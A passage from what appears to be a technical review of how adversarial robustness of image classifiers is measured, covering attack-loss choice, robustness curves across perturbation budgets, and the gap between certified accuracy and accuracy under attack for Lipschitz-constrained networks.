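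It is puzzling that the penalty could have misled the attack at L = 1. When Khan and colleagues later varied L, they found the penalty almost inactive at 0.707 and above, and a penalty of exactly zero has no gradient to mislead an attack. But they measured it on random noise, and an attack can stretch the embedding much more than noise does. In the linear example earlier, FGSM moved the score about 28 times as far as random changes of the same size. If the faulty attack compared the original image with the perturbed one, the penalty could have been active at L = 1. Even a tiny penalty gradient could have determined the sign step wherever the network was so confident that the classification loss had an even smaller gradient. Khan and colleagues do not describe the faulty attack in enough detail to tell whether either happened.

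In an earlier conference paper, *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, Khalid and Paaßen (2026) also used L = 1, with a penalty weight of 10, and tested the networks with FGSM. They do not state which loss FGSM maximised, and the later paper does not say whether the mistake affected the earlier results.

An extra term in the attack's loss does not always distort the result. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) compares 50-step attacks on a CIFAR-10 network whose training loss includes such a term. Accuracy was 34.68% when the attack used cross-entropy and 34.52% when it used the full training loss, a difference within the random variation of PGD.

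In other cases a mismatch changes the measured robustness a lot. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a system that detects adversarial images with either of two scores, RT and LT, or a combination of them. Each was weakest when the attack targeted it. The system using LT kept 46.48% robust accuracy when the attack targeted LT and 64.49% when it targeted RT. These are detection scores rather than class scores, but an evaluator who ran only the attack on RT would have overstated robustness by 18 percentage points.

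### A different loss for each classification head

In their final experiments, Khan and colleagues removed the penalty from the attack. They compared three heads on the same embedding network: a linear layer, a linear support-vector machine (SVM), and a prototype head called GLVQ, which picks the class whose stored example is nearest in the embedding. They attacked the linear and SVM heads with cross-entropy and the prototype head with the GLVQ loss. These attacks all target the decision, but any difference in accuracy between the heads may now come from the attack losses as well as the heads.

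Attacked accuracies are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so they do not determine which head is more robust. If the cross-entropy attack is weaker, the prototype head's real advantage is larger than the measured one. If the GLVQ attack is weaker, the advantage is smaller and may not exist.

Training pushes a linear SVM to score the true class at 1 or more and every other class at −1 or less, so the gaps between scores can be small enough to weaken a cross-entropy attack. The linear head was trained with cross-entropy, which can produce much larger gaps. The same attack loss may therefore work better on one head than the other.

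The standard GLVQ loss is

(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻),

where d⁺ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of the true class and d⁻ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Khan and colleagues pass this through a sigmoid function, which does not change the gradient's direction. The loss is positive exactly when the head makes an error. But it also rises when the input moves away from both prototypes, because the two distances then become more similar in proportion.

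This can trap PGD. Suppose the embedding leaves inputs unchanged. The true class's prototype is at (0, 0), the rival's is at (4, 2), the input is at (1, −2), and the ℓ∞ budget is 1.75.

| Point | d⁺ | d⁻ | GLVQ loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input (1, −2) | 5.0 | 25.0 | −0.67 | correct |
| Where PGD with the GLVQ loss stops (2.75, −3.75) | 21.6 | 34.6 | −0.23 | correct |
| An error within the budget (2.75, −0.25) | 7.6 | 6.6 | 0.07 | wrong |

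From the original input, PGD on the GLVQ loss moves right and down to a corner of the budget, where it gets stuck because the gradient still points outwards. An attack on the plain difference d⁺ − d⁻ moves right and up at every step and finds the error. The GLVQ attack would also succeed from some random starting points, but Khan and colleagues used only one per image.

Tramèr and colleagues found a large effect of this kind on a similar head. Pang and colleagues' defence assigns an image to the class with the nearest fixed centre and uses the negative distances to the centres as logits. The highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 24% under a cross-entropy attack and 18% after Tramèr and colleagues divided the logits by a large constant. When they minimised the squared distance to each wrong class's centre in turn, accuracy fell below 0.5%. The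 logit scale therefore explained only a small part of the apparent robustness.

An evaluator can separate the effect of the head from that of the attack loss by attacking every head with several losses. The prototype head's negative distances can serve as logits, so cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR all apply to it, in addition to the GLVQ loss. The evaluator can use the same three losses on the linear and SVM heads, with cross-entropy at several logit scales. If the prototype head still classifies more images correctly under every loss used on it than the other heads do, a poor choice among these losses is no longer a likely explanation for its lead.

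### GAIRAT: a ranking that depended on the attack

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, introduced GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that concentrates on images near the decision boundary. It counts the PGD steps κ for which an image keeps its correct label, out of at most K, and weights the image's loss by

(1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))) / 2.

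Here λ is an offset that shifts the weights, not a penalty weight. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that the network already misclassifies has a weight of almost 1, one that survives five steps has 0.5, and one that survives all ten has about 0.00005, so it has almost no effect on training.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reported 53.76% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD for the final network, compared with 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT and multiplied its logits by 10 while computing the attack. This lowered its accuracy to 43.89%, whereas running PGD for 200 small steps had barely lowered it.

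The same factor weakened the attack on the network trained with ordinary adversarial training, which kept 52.61% accuracy. That network's accuracy was lowest at its original scale, so no single scale was a fair test of both networks.

Hitaj and colleagues suggest that rescaling restored a gradient that had almost vanished, and compare the rescaling with Croce and Hein's experiment. But Croce and Hein divided very large logits, whereas multiplying by 10 widens the gaps between logits and makes underflow more likely. The small-logit effect from the previous section fits the result better. Under GAIRAT, widening the margins of images that already resist PGD reduces the training loss only slightly. If the logit gaps for these images stay small, multiplying the logits strengthens a cross-entropy attack. Measuring the gaps would test this explanation.

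*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares the two training methods on one architecture, averaged over five runs.

| Attack on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | Ordinary adversarial training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps | 49.43% | 58.74% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 49.12% | 55.64% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 53.38% | 45.57% |
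| AutoAttack | 48.46% | 40.30% |

GAIRAT led by 9 percentage points under PGD and trailed by 8 under AutoAttack. The paper's own reweighting method, MAIL, had the same problem to a lesser degree. One variant's accuracy was 58.86% under PGD but 47.10% under AutoAttack, slightly below that of ordinary adversarial training. Another variant, which combined MAIL with TRADES, had the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the comparison, 53.90%.

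*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) repeats the logit-rescaling test with factors from 0.1 to 100. The accuracy of GAIRAT and MAIL tended to fall as the factor rose, but the paper concludes that logit scaling is not the worst-case attack. Zhang and colleagues themselves concede that GAIRAT does not perform equally well against all attacks.

### Counting only the inputs that survive every loss

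These cases suggest a procedure for an evaluator who attacks a Lipschitz-constrained network:

1. Identify the scores whose order decides the label, such as logits or negative distances to prototypes. Compute the attack loss from these scores alone, without training penalties or image weights.
2. Run cross-entropy at several logit scales, the margin loss and targeted DLR. For a prototype head, add the GLVQ loss and the distance to each wrong class's prototype. Give every network in the comparison the same number of steps and starting points.
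3. Record the margin at each step as well as the attacked loss. If the loss rises while the margin stays the same, the attack is probably following the wrong gradient.
4. Check the label at every step on the unmodified network, and count the input as broken if any perturbation within the budget changes a correct prediction.
5. Count an input as robust only if the network classifies it correctly without a perturbation and under every attack.

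Step 5 is stricter than reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack. For one CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang, Croce and Hein measured an accuracy of 59.09% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 33.61% with targeted DLR, 31.19% under FAB and 64.22% under Square Attack. Only 29.35% of the images were classified correctly under all four. For a deterministic network, adding another loss cannot make this count underestimate robust accuracy.

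Tramèr and colleagues found that one randomized defence misclassified 5% to 10% of unperturbed images on any given run, so an attacker could succeed just by submitting the same image repeatedly. For networks with random elements, Croce and Hein average the results over several runs.

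## Measuring accuracy across a range of perturbation budgets

Each measurement of accuracy under attack applies to a single perturbation budget ε that the evaluator chose. A different choice can reverse the ranking of two networks, so a more informative evaluation plots accuracy against ε over a range of values, producing a robustness curve.

### Building the curve

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed such curves to separate the analysis of robustness from the choice of a threshold. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the curve through distances. Let d(x) be the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify x, or zero if the network already misclassifies it. The true robustness curve is

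ρ(ε) = the share of test inputs with d(x) > ε.

Suppose five images have distances of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. Accuracy is 80% without an attack. It falls to 60% at ε = 0.1, 20% at ε = 0.3, and zero at ε = 0.8.

Computing d(x) exactly is too hard for most networks, but two other curves bound the true accuracy curve. Replacing d(x) with the certified radius gives the lower bound, and replacing it with the length of the shortest perturbation that an attack found gives the upper bound. All three curves equal the ordinary accuracy at a budget of zero.

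Running the network once per image is enough to draw the whole certified accuracy curve, because the evaluator can compare each image's certified radius with every budget. PGD needs a new run at each budget, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests saving computation with a binary search over the budget for each image. Ten steps locate the distance to the nearest error to within about a thousandth of the starting range, provided that PGD succeeds at every budget larger than that distance.

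### Curves that cross

Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at a series of budgets on 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images for each. One CIFAR-10 network was adversarially trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, and another against ℓ∞ attacks only. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks was more accurate, at 71.1% compared with 58.9%, but at larger budgets the network trained against all three was more accurate.

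Such reversals were common in ℓ2, where 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places, but Scionis and colleagues found only one pair whose curves crossed beyond the usual budget. When many curves lie close together, a small difference in accuracy can move a network several places, so some rank changes may mean little.

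The certified accuracy curves of Lipschitz-constrained networks can cross too. Among Prach and Lampert's networks, the one with a target radius of 1/4 had slightly higher certified accuracy at 36/255 than the one with a target radius of 1, but its certified accuracy was almost 15 percentage points lower at 108/255.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can also rank the same networks differently. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the CPL layer, plots both curves for CPL, SOC and Cayley networks. On CIFAR-100, CPL had slightly lower certified accuracy than SOC. CPL did best under ten steps of PGD, and on CIFAR-10 it led one of the SOC networks by more than 10 percentage points at ε = 0.8. An attack with more steps might reduce that lead. Other papers give only a few points on each curve. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz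 Neural Networks* (2023), for example, tests its SLL networks at budgets of 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 1.

A single number can summarise the curve without anyone having to choose a budget. Finlay and colleagues use the median distance, the budget at which the network misclassifies half the test images. On CIFAR-10, their undefended network had a median ℓ2 distance of 0.09. The distance rose to 0.56 when they combined adversarial training, their gradient penalty and an extra layer that limits the logits.

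Scionis and colleagues use the area under the curve, which equals the mean distance if the curve extends to zero accuracy (both are 0.3 in the five-image example). They divide this area by that of an imaginary network that matches the most robust real network on each image. The two CIFAR-10 networks whose curves cross score almost the same, 60.4% and 59.5%, although their accuracies differ by 12 percentage points at ε = 0.5. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show whether a network is more robust to small perturbations or to large ones, so someone who expects attacks of a certain size still needs the curve.

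Each curve also applies to a single norm. The CIFAR-10 network with the largest area under its curve in ℓ∞ ranked sixteenth out of twenty in ℓ2.

### What one budget implies about another

Every perturbation within a small budget is also within a larger one. If no perturbation of length up to 0.5 changes a prediction, none of length up to 0.25 does either, and an error that an attack finds within 0.5 is still available to an attacker with a budget of 1. It follows that:

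- Certified accuracy at ε is a lower bound on true robust accuracy at ε and every smaller budget.
- Attacked accuracy at ε is an upper bound on true robust accuracy at ε and every larger budget.

The network in the first section classified 80% of its test images correctly. At ε, its certified accuracy was 45% and its accuracy under attack was 60%. These figures also bound its true robust accuracy at other budgets.

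| Budget | Lowest possible robust accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ε/2 | 45% | 80% |
| ε | 45% | 60% |
| 2ε | 0% | 60% |

The 60% accuracy under attack at ε is not an upper bound on robust accuracy at ε/2, because every error the attack found may have needed more than half the budget. A certificate covers only perturbations within its radius, so the 45% certified accuracy at ε is not guaranteed at 2ε.

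Suppose a paper certifies 30% of images at a budget of 0.5 and reports 60% accuracy under attack at 0.25. The true robust accuracy is then between 30% and 60% at every budget from 0.25 to 0.5. If the paper instead certifies at 0.25 and attacks at 0.5, no budget has both a lower bound from the certificate and an upper bound from the attack.

The same reasoning can save computation when an evaluator compares networks. Scionis and colleagues suggest first attacking a new network with a set of attacks that needs little computation. If the new network's curve is already below that of an established network under a more computationally intensive set, they reject the new network, because further attacks can only lower its curve. However, the established network's curve is also only an upper bound, so a stronger attack might lower it too.

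If a Lipschitz-constrained network's certified accuracy is higher than another network's accuracy under attack at the same budget, on the same images and in the same norm, then the constrained network is more robust at that budget, and no future attack can reverse that ranking.

### Checking a measured curve

An accuracy curve measured under attack indicates a faulty attack if it has a shape that the true robustness curve can't have. The first check is that accuracy never rises as the budget grows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises that the attack's success rate should strictly increase, which is slightly too strict, because the true curve is flat over any range of budgets that contains no image's distance to its nearest adversarial example.

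FGSM can fail this check even when the code is correct, because it tests only the end of a single step. The earlier score |a − 0.5| − 0.1 is negative only when a is between 0.4 and 0.6. Starting from a = 0, FGSM finds the error with a budget of 0.5 but misses it with a budget of 0.7, because the step ends at a = 0.7. If an attack succeeds on an image at one budget, an evaluator can correct the curve by counting that image as broken at every larger budget.

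At any budget, the model's accuracy under PGD should be no higher than under FGSM. If it is higher, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting the loss at each step for a single image. If the loss does not mostly move in the attacker's favour, a smaller step size may help.

A very large budget should reduce accuracy to chance level or below. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change every value to 0.5, making every image the same uniform grey. A deterministic network has to give them all the same label. Since each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, true robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 cannot exceed 10%. If measured accuracy is higher, the attack has missed some adversarial examples, whatever the network's architecture or training.

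Accuracy should collapse well before that budget on many image datasets. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, whereas people can often still read MNIST digits at 0.3. It also gives an ℓ2 limit for MNIST, where the median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. The plot should extend far enough for accuracy under attack to reach zero.

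These limits apply only when the pixel scale is known. Khalid and Paaßen tested MNIST networks with FGSM at budgets up to 6.0 but do not state the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets an attacker replace any image with any other. Their larger budgets therefore make sense only if the pixels used a different scale or the attack could produce pixel values outside the valid range.

### The six models of Khan and colleagues

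In their later paper, Khan and colleagues put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and plotted curves for six models on three image collections. The models pair each of two versions of an embedding network, one trained with the noise-based penalty on stretched distances and one without it, with each of three heads. The heads are the linear layer, the linear SVM and the GLVQ prototype head described in the previous section.

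The embedding network and the linear head are first trained together for 50 epochs. The network's weights are then fixed while the SVM and the prototypes are trained to separate the embedded images. The prototype head has one prototype per class, which starts as a random training image and remains an image throughout training, so a person can view it.

A theorem motivates the penalty. If the head's decision does not change when the embedding moves by at most r, and the embedding network is L-Lipschitz around the image, then the decision does not change when the image moves by at most r/L.

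For the prototype head, r is half the difference between the embedded image's distance to the nearest prototype of any other class and its distance to the nearest prototype of the true class. Moving the embedded image by r shortens the first distance by at most r and lengthens the second by at most r, so no other class's prototype can become closer than the true class's. If the distances are 0.5 and 0.3, r is 0.1, and a proven L of 0.032 would give a certified radius, r/L, of about 3.1. Lowering L does not automatically enlarge this radius, because it also brings the embedded images and prototypes closer together, which reduces r.

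Khan and colleagues set the target L to 0.032 and the penalty weight λ to 10, and draw new noise for every batch. The third dataset, Imagenette, contains images from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, resized to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 60,000 | 50,000 | 9,469 |
| Numbers in the embedding | 16 | 64 | 64 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
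| ℓ∞ budgets for FGSM and PGD | 41, from 0 to 0.4 | 35, from 0 to 17/255 | 35, from 0 to 17/255 |
| PGD steps | 40 | 20 | 20 |

PGD starts from one random point per image and uses a step size of 2.5ε divided by the number of steps. Together, the steps can cover 2.5ε, enough to move a pixel across its whole allowed range. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack uses nine rounds of binary search with 1,000 steps each and produces a mean distance instead of a curve. For the final attacks, Khan and colleagues removed the training penalty that had distorted their preliminary results.

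They split each collection into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and averaged the results over the five possible splits. The table shows accuracy without an attack.

| Head | Penalty | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | no | 98.24% | 78.97% | 73.20% |
| SVM | no | 98.34% | 78.79% | 78.14% |
| Prototype | no | 97.82% | 79.18% | 76.40% |
| Linear | yes | 98.36% | 76.31% | 65.19% |
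| SVM | yes | 98.46% | 76.82% | 68.35% |
| Prototype | yes | 98.09% | 76.49% | 67.19% |

The penalty did not reduce accuracy on MNIST, but it did by two to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and eight to ten on Imagenette. Khan and colleagues attribute the drop on Imagenette to the constrained network training more slowly, since it had the same 50 passes as the unconstrained one.

### Results on MNIST

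The constrained prototype model was the most robust on MNIST. At ε = 0.20, it kept about 81% accuracy under FGSM and 53% under PGD, while every unconstrained model had fallen to near zero under PGD. The 28-percentage-point gap between the two attacks means the FGSM curve greatly overstates the model's robustness at this budget.

The constrained model's 53% accuracy is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and a stronger attack might lower it. The unconstrained models' accuracy at this budget is already near zero, so it can't fall much further. The constrained model's true lead is therefore at most about 53 percentage points and may be much smaller.

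At ε = 0.40, the largest budget plotted, the constrained prototype model still had about 43% accuracy under FGSM. This does not fail the grey-image check, because a budget of 0.40 can only bring black to 0.4 and white to 0.6, which leaves a faint digit. The check applies from ε = 0.5, which is beyond the plotted range.

Khan and colleagues conclude that on MNIST this model changes its prediction only when a person would also struggle to recognise the digit. Their own PGD result contradicts this. The attack fools the model on almost half the images at ε = 0.20, and people can often read the digits even at ε = 0.3.

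Carlini and Wagner's attack gives a different view of the penalty's effect. The table lists the mean ℓ2 distance to the errors it found.

| Collection and head | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 0.91 | 1.79 |
| MNIST, SVM | 0.91 | 1.79 |
| MNIST, prototype | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10, prototype | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette, prototype | 0.387 | 0.414 |

On MNIST, the penalty almost doubled the distance for every head, with a slightly larger relative gain for the linear and SVM heads than for the prototype head. Comparing the same head with and without the penalty is fairer than comparing different heads, because Khan and colleagues attacked different heads with different losses.

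### Weaker results on colour images

On CIFAR-10, the constrained prototype model again had the highest accuracy under FGSM and PGD, but Carlini and Wagner's attack found errors at the same mean distance with and without the penalty. The prototype head had a clearer effect than the penalty, since even without it the prototype model was more robust than the unconstrained linear and SVM models under all three attacks.

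The paper is inconsistent about whether the penalty helped the linear and SVM heads on CIFAR-10. Its results section says that both heads clearly outperformed their unconstrained counterparts at small budgets and that the advantage shrank as ε grew. Its discussion section says that neither head outperformed its unconstrained counterpart and that the improvement occurred only on MNIST.

Neither passage gives a number. The constrained versions start about two to three percentage points behind at ε = 0, so any gain at small budgets requires the curves to cross. The two passages are compatible only if the discussion refers to larger budgets, which it does not state. Readers who rely on this gain should take its size and the budgets at which it appears from the plotted curves.

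On Imagenette, the most robust model depended on the attack. Under PGD, the constrained SVM was the most robust at the budgets where the models still had substantial accuracy, followed by the constrained prototype model. Under FGSM, the constrained prototype model was the most accurate from about ε = 4/255 upward, although at 17/255 its accuracy was only 10.8%.

Khan and colleagues treat the FGSM result as their main evidence on Imagenette because it was stable across the five splits. But a stable result can still overestimate robustness, because an attack can miss the same errors on every split. Where PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, the PGD result is the closer estimate of true robustness, however much it varied across splits.

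The increase from 0.387 to 0.414 in the Carlini-Wagner distance on Imagenette is within one standard deviation. The distance for the unconstrained linear model changed from 0.36 to 0.46 between two runs of the experiment, almost four times as much, although that model does not use the penalty.

Khan and colleagues list the single random start and the absence of AutoAttack among their limitations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that at least ten random starts have proved effective. AutoAttack would also have made the heads easier to compare by applying the same losses to all of them.

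### Why these results certify nothing

The theorem requires an upper bound on L that holds in every direction around an image. Khan and colleagues checked the inequality only on noisy copies of training images, and it often failed even there. At λ = 10, the network exceeded the target of 0.032 on 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 and 55% on Imagenette. The mean stretch across the sampled pairs was 0.028 on MNIST, 0.081 on CIFAR-10 and 0.041 on Imagenette.

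A larger penalty weight reduced the violations but did not eliminate them, and it greatly lowered accuracy on the colour images. Each cell gives the share of pairs that violated the constraint, followed by accuracy without an attack.

| Penalty weight λ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87%, 98.5% | 100%, 78.1% | 98%, 76.4% |
| 10 | 25%, 98.3% | 95%, 75.5% | 55%, 66.5% |
| 100 | 4%, 98.1% | 40%, 67.0% | 13%, 30.7% |

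Even a violation rate of zero would not have shown that the network satisfies the constraint, because random noise rarely points in the direction that the network stretches most. If the MNIST embedding were linear around an image, it would have at most 16 non-zero singular values, because it maps 784 numbers to 16. The average squared stretch over random directions would be the sum of the squared singular values divided by 784, while the largest square would be at least a sixteenth of that sum. The largest stretch would therefore be at least √(784/16) = 7 times the root-mean-square stretch. A typical stretch of 0.028 would then mean that L is at least about 0.2, six times the target. The real embedding is not linear, so this only illustrates how a network can satisfy the constraint on typical noise and still violate it badly in the direction an attacker would choose.

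In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) compared sampling with proof on small networks for clothing images and traffic signs. Random perturbations satisfied two robustness constraints other than the Lipschitz inequality in 100% and more than 98% of cases, results they describe as deceptively good. They then used Marabou, a program that checks every perturbation within a budget, and it did not confirm the Lipschitz inequality for any image on any of their networks, including those trained to satisfy it.

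That training still had a benefit. For 34.0% of the clothing images, Marabou proved that no perturbation within the budget changed the predicted class, compared with 1.5% for an ordinary network. For the traffic signs, the figures were 4.5% and 0.5%. Training that encourages a Lipschitz bound can increase provable robustness even where the bound fails. In these experiments, the proof came from checking the network after training, which Khan and colleagues did not do.

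## Why accuracy under attack is higher than certified accuracy

When a certificate is valid, accuracy under attack is at least as high as certified accuracy at the same budget. On the classifiers compared below, the gap ranges from less than a tenth of a percentage point to 32 points. It has three causes:

- The computed Lipschitz constant is higher than the network's true constant.
- The network is less steep near the input than it is elsewhere, but the constant has to cover the steepest place.
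- The attack misses errors that exist.

The certified radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest error if the bound on the Lipschitz constant is loose or the network's output changes more slowly near the input than the bound allows. Accuracy under attack is also too high when the attack fails to find an error that exists.

### The three causes in one example

Suppose a two-class network produces a single score, which is positive for the correct class, so the factor of √2 does not apply. At one image the score is 1.2. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 4, but the network's true constant is 2, and the score changes that fast only far from the image. Within a distance of 1 from the image, the score changes by at most 1.2 per unit of distance, and in one direction it falls at that rate until it reaches zero at distance 1. An attack follows a slightly different direction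 and finds an error a little further away.

| Distance from the image | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 1.2 / 4 | 0.30 |
| Radius the true constant would give | 1.2 / 2 | 0.60 |
| Nearest error | 1.2 / 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Error the attack finds | search | 1.25 |

The evaluator knows only the 0.30 and the 1.25, which differ by 0.95. The loose constant accounts for 0.30 of that difference, the gentle slope for 0.40 and the missed error for 0.25.

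The image counts towards certified accuracy at budgets up to 0.30 and towards accuracy under attack at budgets below 1.25. Between those budgets it adds to the gap, for reasons that depend on the budget. At ε = 0.5, the true Lipschitz constant would be enough to certify the image. At ε = 0.8, certifying it would require a local bound. At ε = 1.1, the image is not robust, and the attack fails to find a perturbation that causes an error.

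The effects of the three causes also multiply. The attack's distance is 4.17 times the certified radius, which is 2 × 1.67 × 1.25. Each factor is at least 1, so none can exceed the overall ratio. An attack that succeeds close to the certified radius therefore limits all three causes. For example, if the attack had found an error at a distance of 0.33, the computed constant could have been at most 1.1 times the true one.

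With more than two classes, the certificate assumes that the margin changes at its worst-case rate, √2 · L. A perturbation that moves the logits as fast as L allows but raises all ten equally leaves the margin unchanged.

The gap between the two accuracies is zero at a budget of zero and tends to widen as the budget grows. For example, one network of Prach and Lampert had an ordinary accuracy of 77.4% and certified accuracies of 63.0% at 36/255 and 33.0% at 108/255. If an attack found errors at exactly three times each image's certified radius, accuracy under attack at 108/255 would equal certified accuracy at 36/255, so the gap at 108/255 would be 30 points. At 36/255 the gap could be at most 14.4 points, because accuracy under attack can't exceed ordinary accuracy. The gap closes again only at budgets so large that few images are still classified correctly under attack.

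### Certificates and attacks on the same CIFAR-10 networks

In 2019, Li and colleagues measured both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for two networks built from their orthogonal BCOP convolutions. The small network has two convolutional and two linear layers, and the large one has four convolutional and three linear layers. They trained for a margin of 0.7071, which gives a certified radius of 0.5 when L = 1. They ran FGSM, and PGD with the margin loss, on the whole test set and averaged the results over five training runs.

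| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 64.53% | 72.16% |
| FGSM | 51.57% | 64.24% |
| PGD, margin loss | 51.26% | 64.12% |
| Certified at 36/255 | 50.01% | 58.26% |

The paper does not repeat the perturbation budget beside the attack results. If the attacks also used 36/255, accuracy under attack is higher than certified accuracy by 1.25 points for the small network and 5.86 points for the large one.

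The table shows that PGD broke most of the images that each network classifies correctly but cannot certify. In the small network, these images make up 14.52% of the test set, and PGD broke 91% of them. In the large network, they make up 13.90%, and PGD broke 58%. The small network's certificate was therefore close to the best possible at this budget. This conclusion doesn't depend on how good the attack was, since a better attack could only have narrowed the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy.

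The large network's gap is harder to explain. PGD lowered its accuracy by only 0.12 points more than FGSM did, which suggests that the network is nearly linear within the perturbation budget and that few errors remained for PGD's extra steps to find. But both attacks follow the gradient, so they could miss the same errors.

A plausible cause of the gap is that the networks are less steep than their Lipschitz constants allow. Li and colleagues point out that an orthogonal layer with more outputs than inputs preserves the length of its input but can shorten the gradient during backpropagation. The small network's first convolution turns 3,072 numbers into 4,096, and the large one's turns 3,072 into 32,768. A gradient pointing in a random direction would keep about 87% of its length in the first case and 31% in the second. This effect could therefore matter more in the large network, although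 training can preserve much more of the gradient than a random direction would, and Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Li and colleagues also ran two decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted class, on the first 100 test images. The Boundary Attack lowered accuracy from 74.20% to 61.20% on the small network and from 78.40% to 71.00% on the large one. These drops of 13.0 and 7.4 points are close to PGD's 13.3 and 8.0 points on the full test set, so there is no sign of gradient masking. But this check is coarse. With 100 images, a drop of 7.4 points has a sampling error of about 2.6 points, nearly half the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, and they do not report PGD's result on the same 100 images.

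The other decision-based attack, the pointwise attack, left the large network's accuracy at 78.40% and lowered the small network's by 0.2 points. It is designed to change as few pixel values as possible, which is a poor way to keep the ℓ2 length of the perturbation small, so its failure is weak evidence of robustness.

Li and colleagues also list a competing large network trained with the method of *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, with 50.60% certified accuracy and 55.53% accuracy under PGD. These figures come from two different networks, so the difference between them is not the gap for either one. The certified figure comes from the original paper, for a network with 59.76% ordinary accuracy, while the attack was run on a downloaded network with 60.14%.

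### Gaps in the ℓ∞ norm

Anil and colleagues plot accuracy under PGD and a certified lower bound for their MNIST networks, whose ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is 1,000, but do not state the values in the text. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* lists figures for a MaxMin network that it attributes to them, next to its own design, SortNet. A SortNet neuron shifts its inputs, takes their absolute values, sorts them all and sums them with weights that decrease down the list.

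| Network and collection | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin, MNIST | 0.1 | 84.0% | 79.0% | 5.0 |
| MaxMin, MNIST | 0.3 | 34.0% | 2.0% | 32.0 |
| SortNet, MNIST | 0.1 | 98.21% | 98.14% | 0.07 |
| SortNet, MNIST | 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.40% | 1.24 |
| SortNet, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 57.03% | 56.67% | 0.36 |
| SortNet, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 41.50% | 40.39% | 1.11 |

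SortNet's results show that certifying with a Lipschitz constant does not have to produce a large gap. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, all three causes together affect at most 7 images in 10,000.

The MaxMin network's 2.0% at ε = 0.3 is expected given its training. In ℓ∞ both logits can move by as much as 1,000 × 0.3 = 300, so certifying an image at 0.3 takes a margin of more than 600. Anil and colleagues trained for margins of 100 or 300, with a loss that doesn't fall any further once the margin reaches the target. An image that just met the larger target would have a certified radius of 0.15.

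That explains the low certified accuracy but not the 34.0% accuracy under PGD. If the network were as steep as its constant allows all the way to the decision boundary, a perturbation of size 0.15 could cause an image with a margin of 300 to be misclassified, and a good attack would find it. The published figures do not show how much of the gap between the two accuracies comes from errors that PGD missed.

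The reported certified accuracy may also be too high. Anil and colleagues state the condition for a certificate as a margin above 1,000 · ε / 2 in one place and describe a threshold of 1,000 · ε in another. Both are too low, since the correct threshold is 2,000 · ε. If they used either one to draw their certified curve, the curve is too high and the real gap is wider than it appears in the plots.

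### Image segmentation, where the gap grows with the budget

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, such as "cat" or "background". In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), Massena, Friedrich and colleagues built Lipschitz-constrained networks for this task and compared certified pixel accuracy with pixel accuracy under attack.

Each pixel has its own margin and so its own certified radius. A simple certificate would treat every pixel with a radius below ε as lost. Massena and colleagues do better by using the fact that one perturbation has to fool all the pixels at once. The network's whole output, with the logits of every pixel, moves by at most L · ε. To flip a pixel with radius R, the attacker must spend at least L · R of that movement on the pixel's own logits. Different pixels have separate logits, so in ℓ2 the squares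 of these amounts add up, and an attacker can flip a set of pixels only if

R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₙ² ≤ ε².

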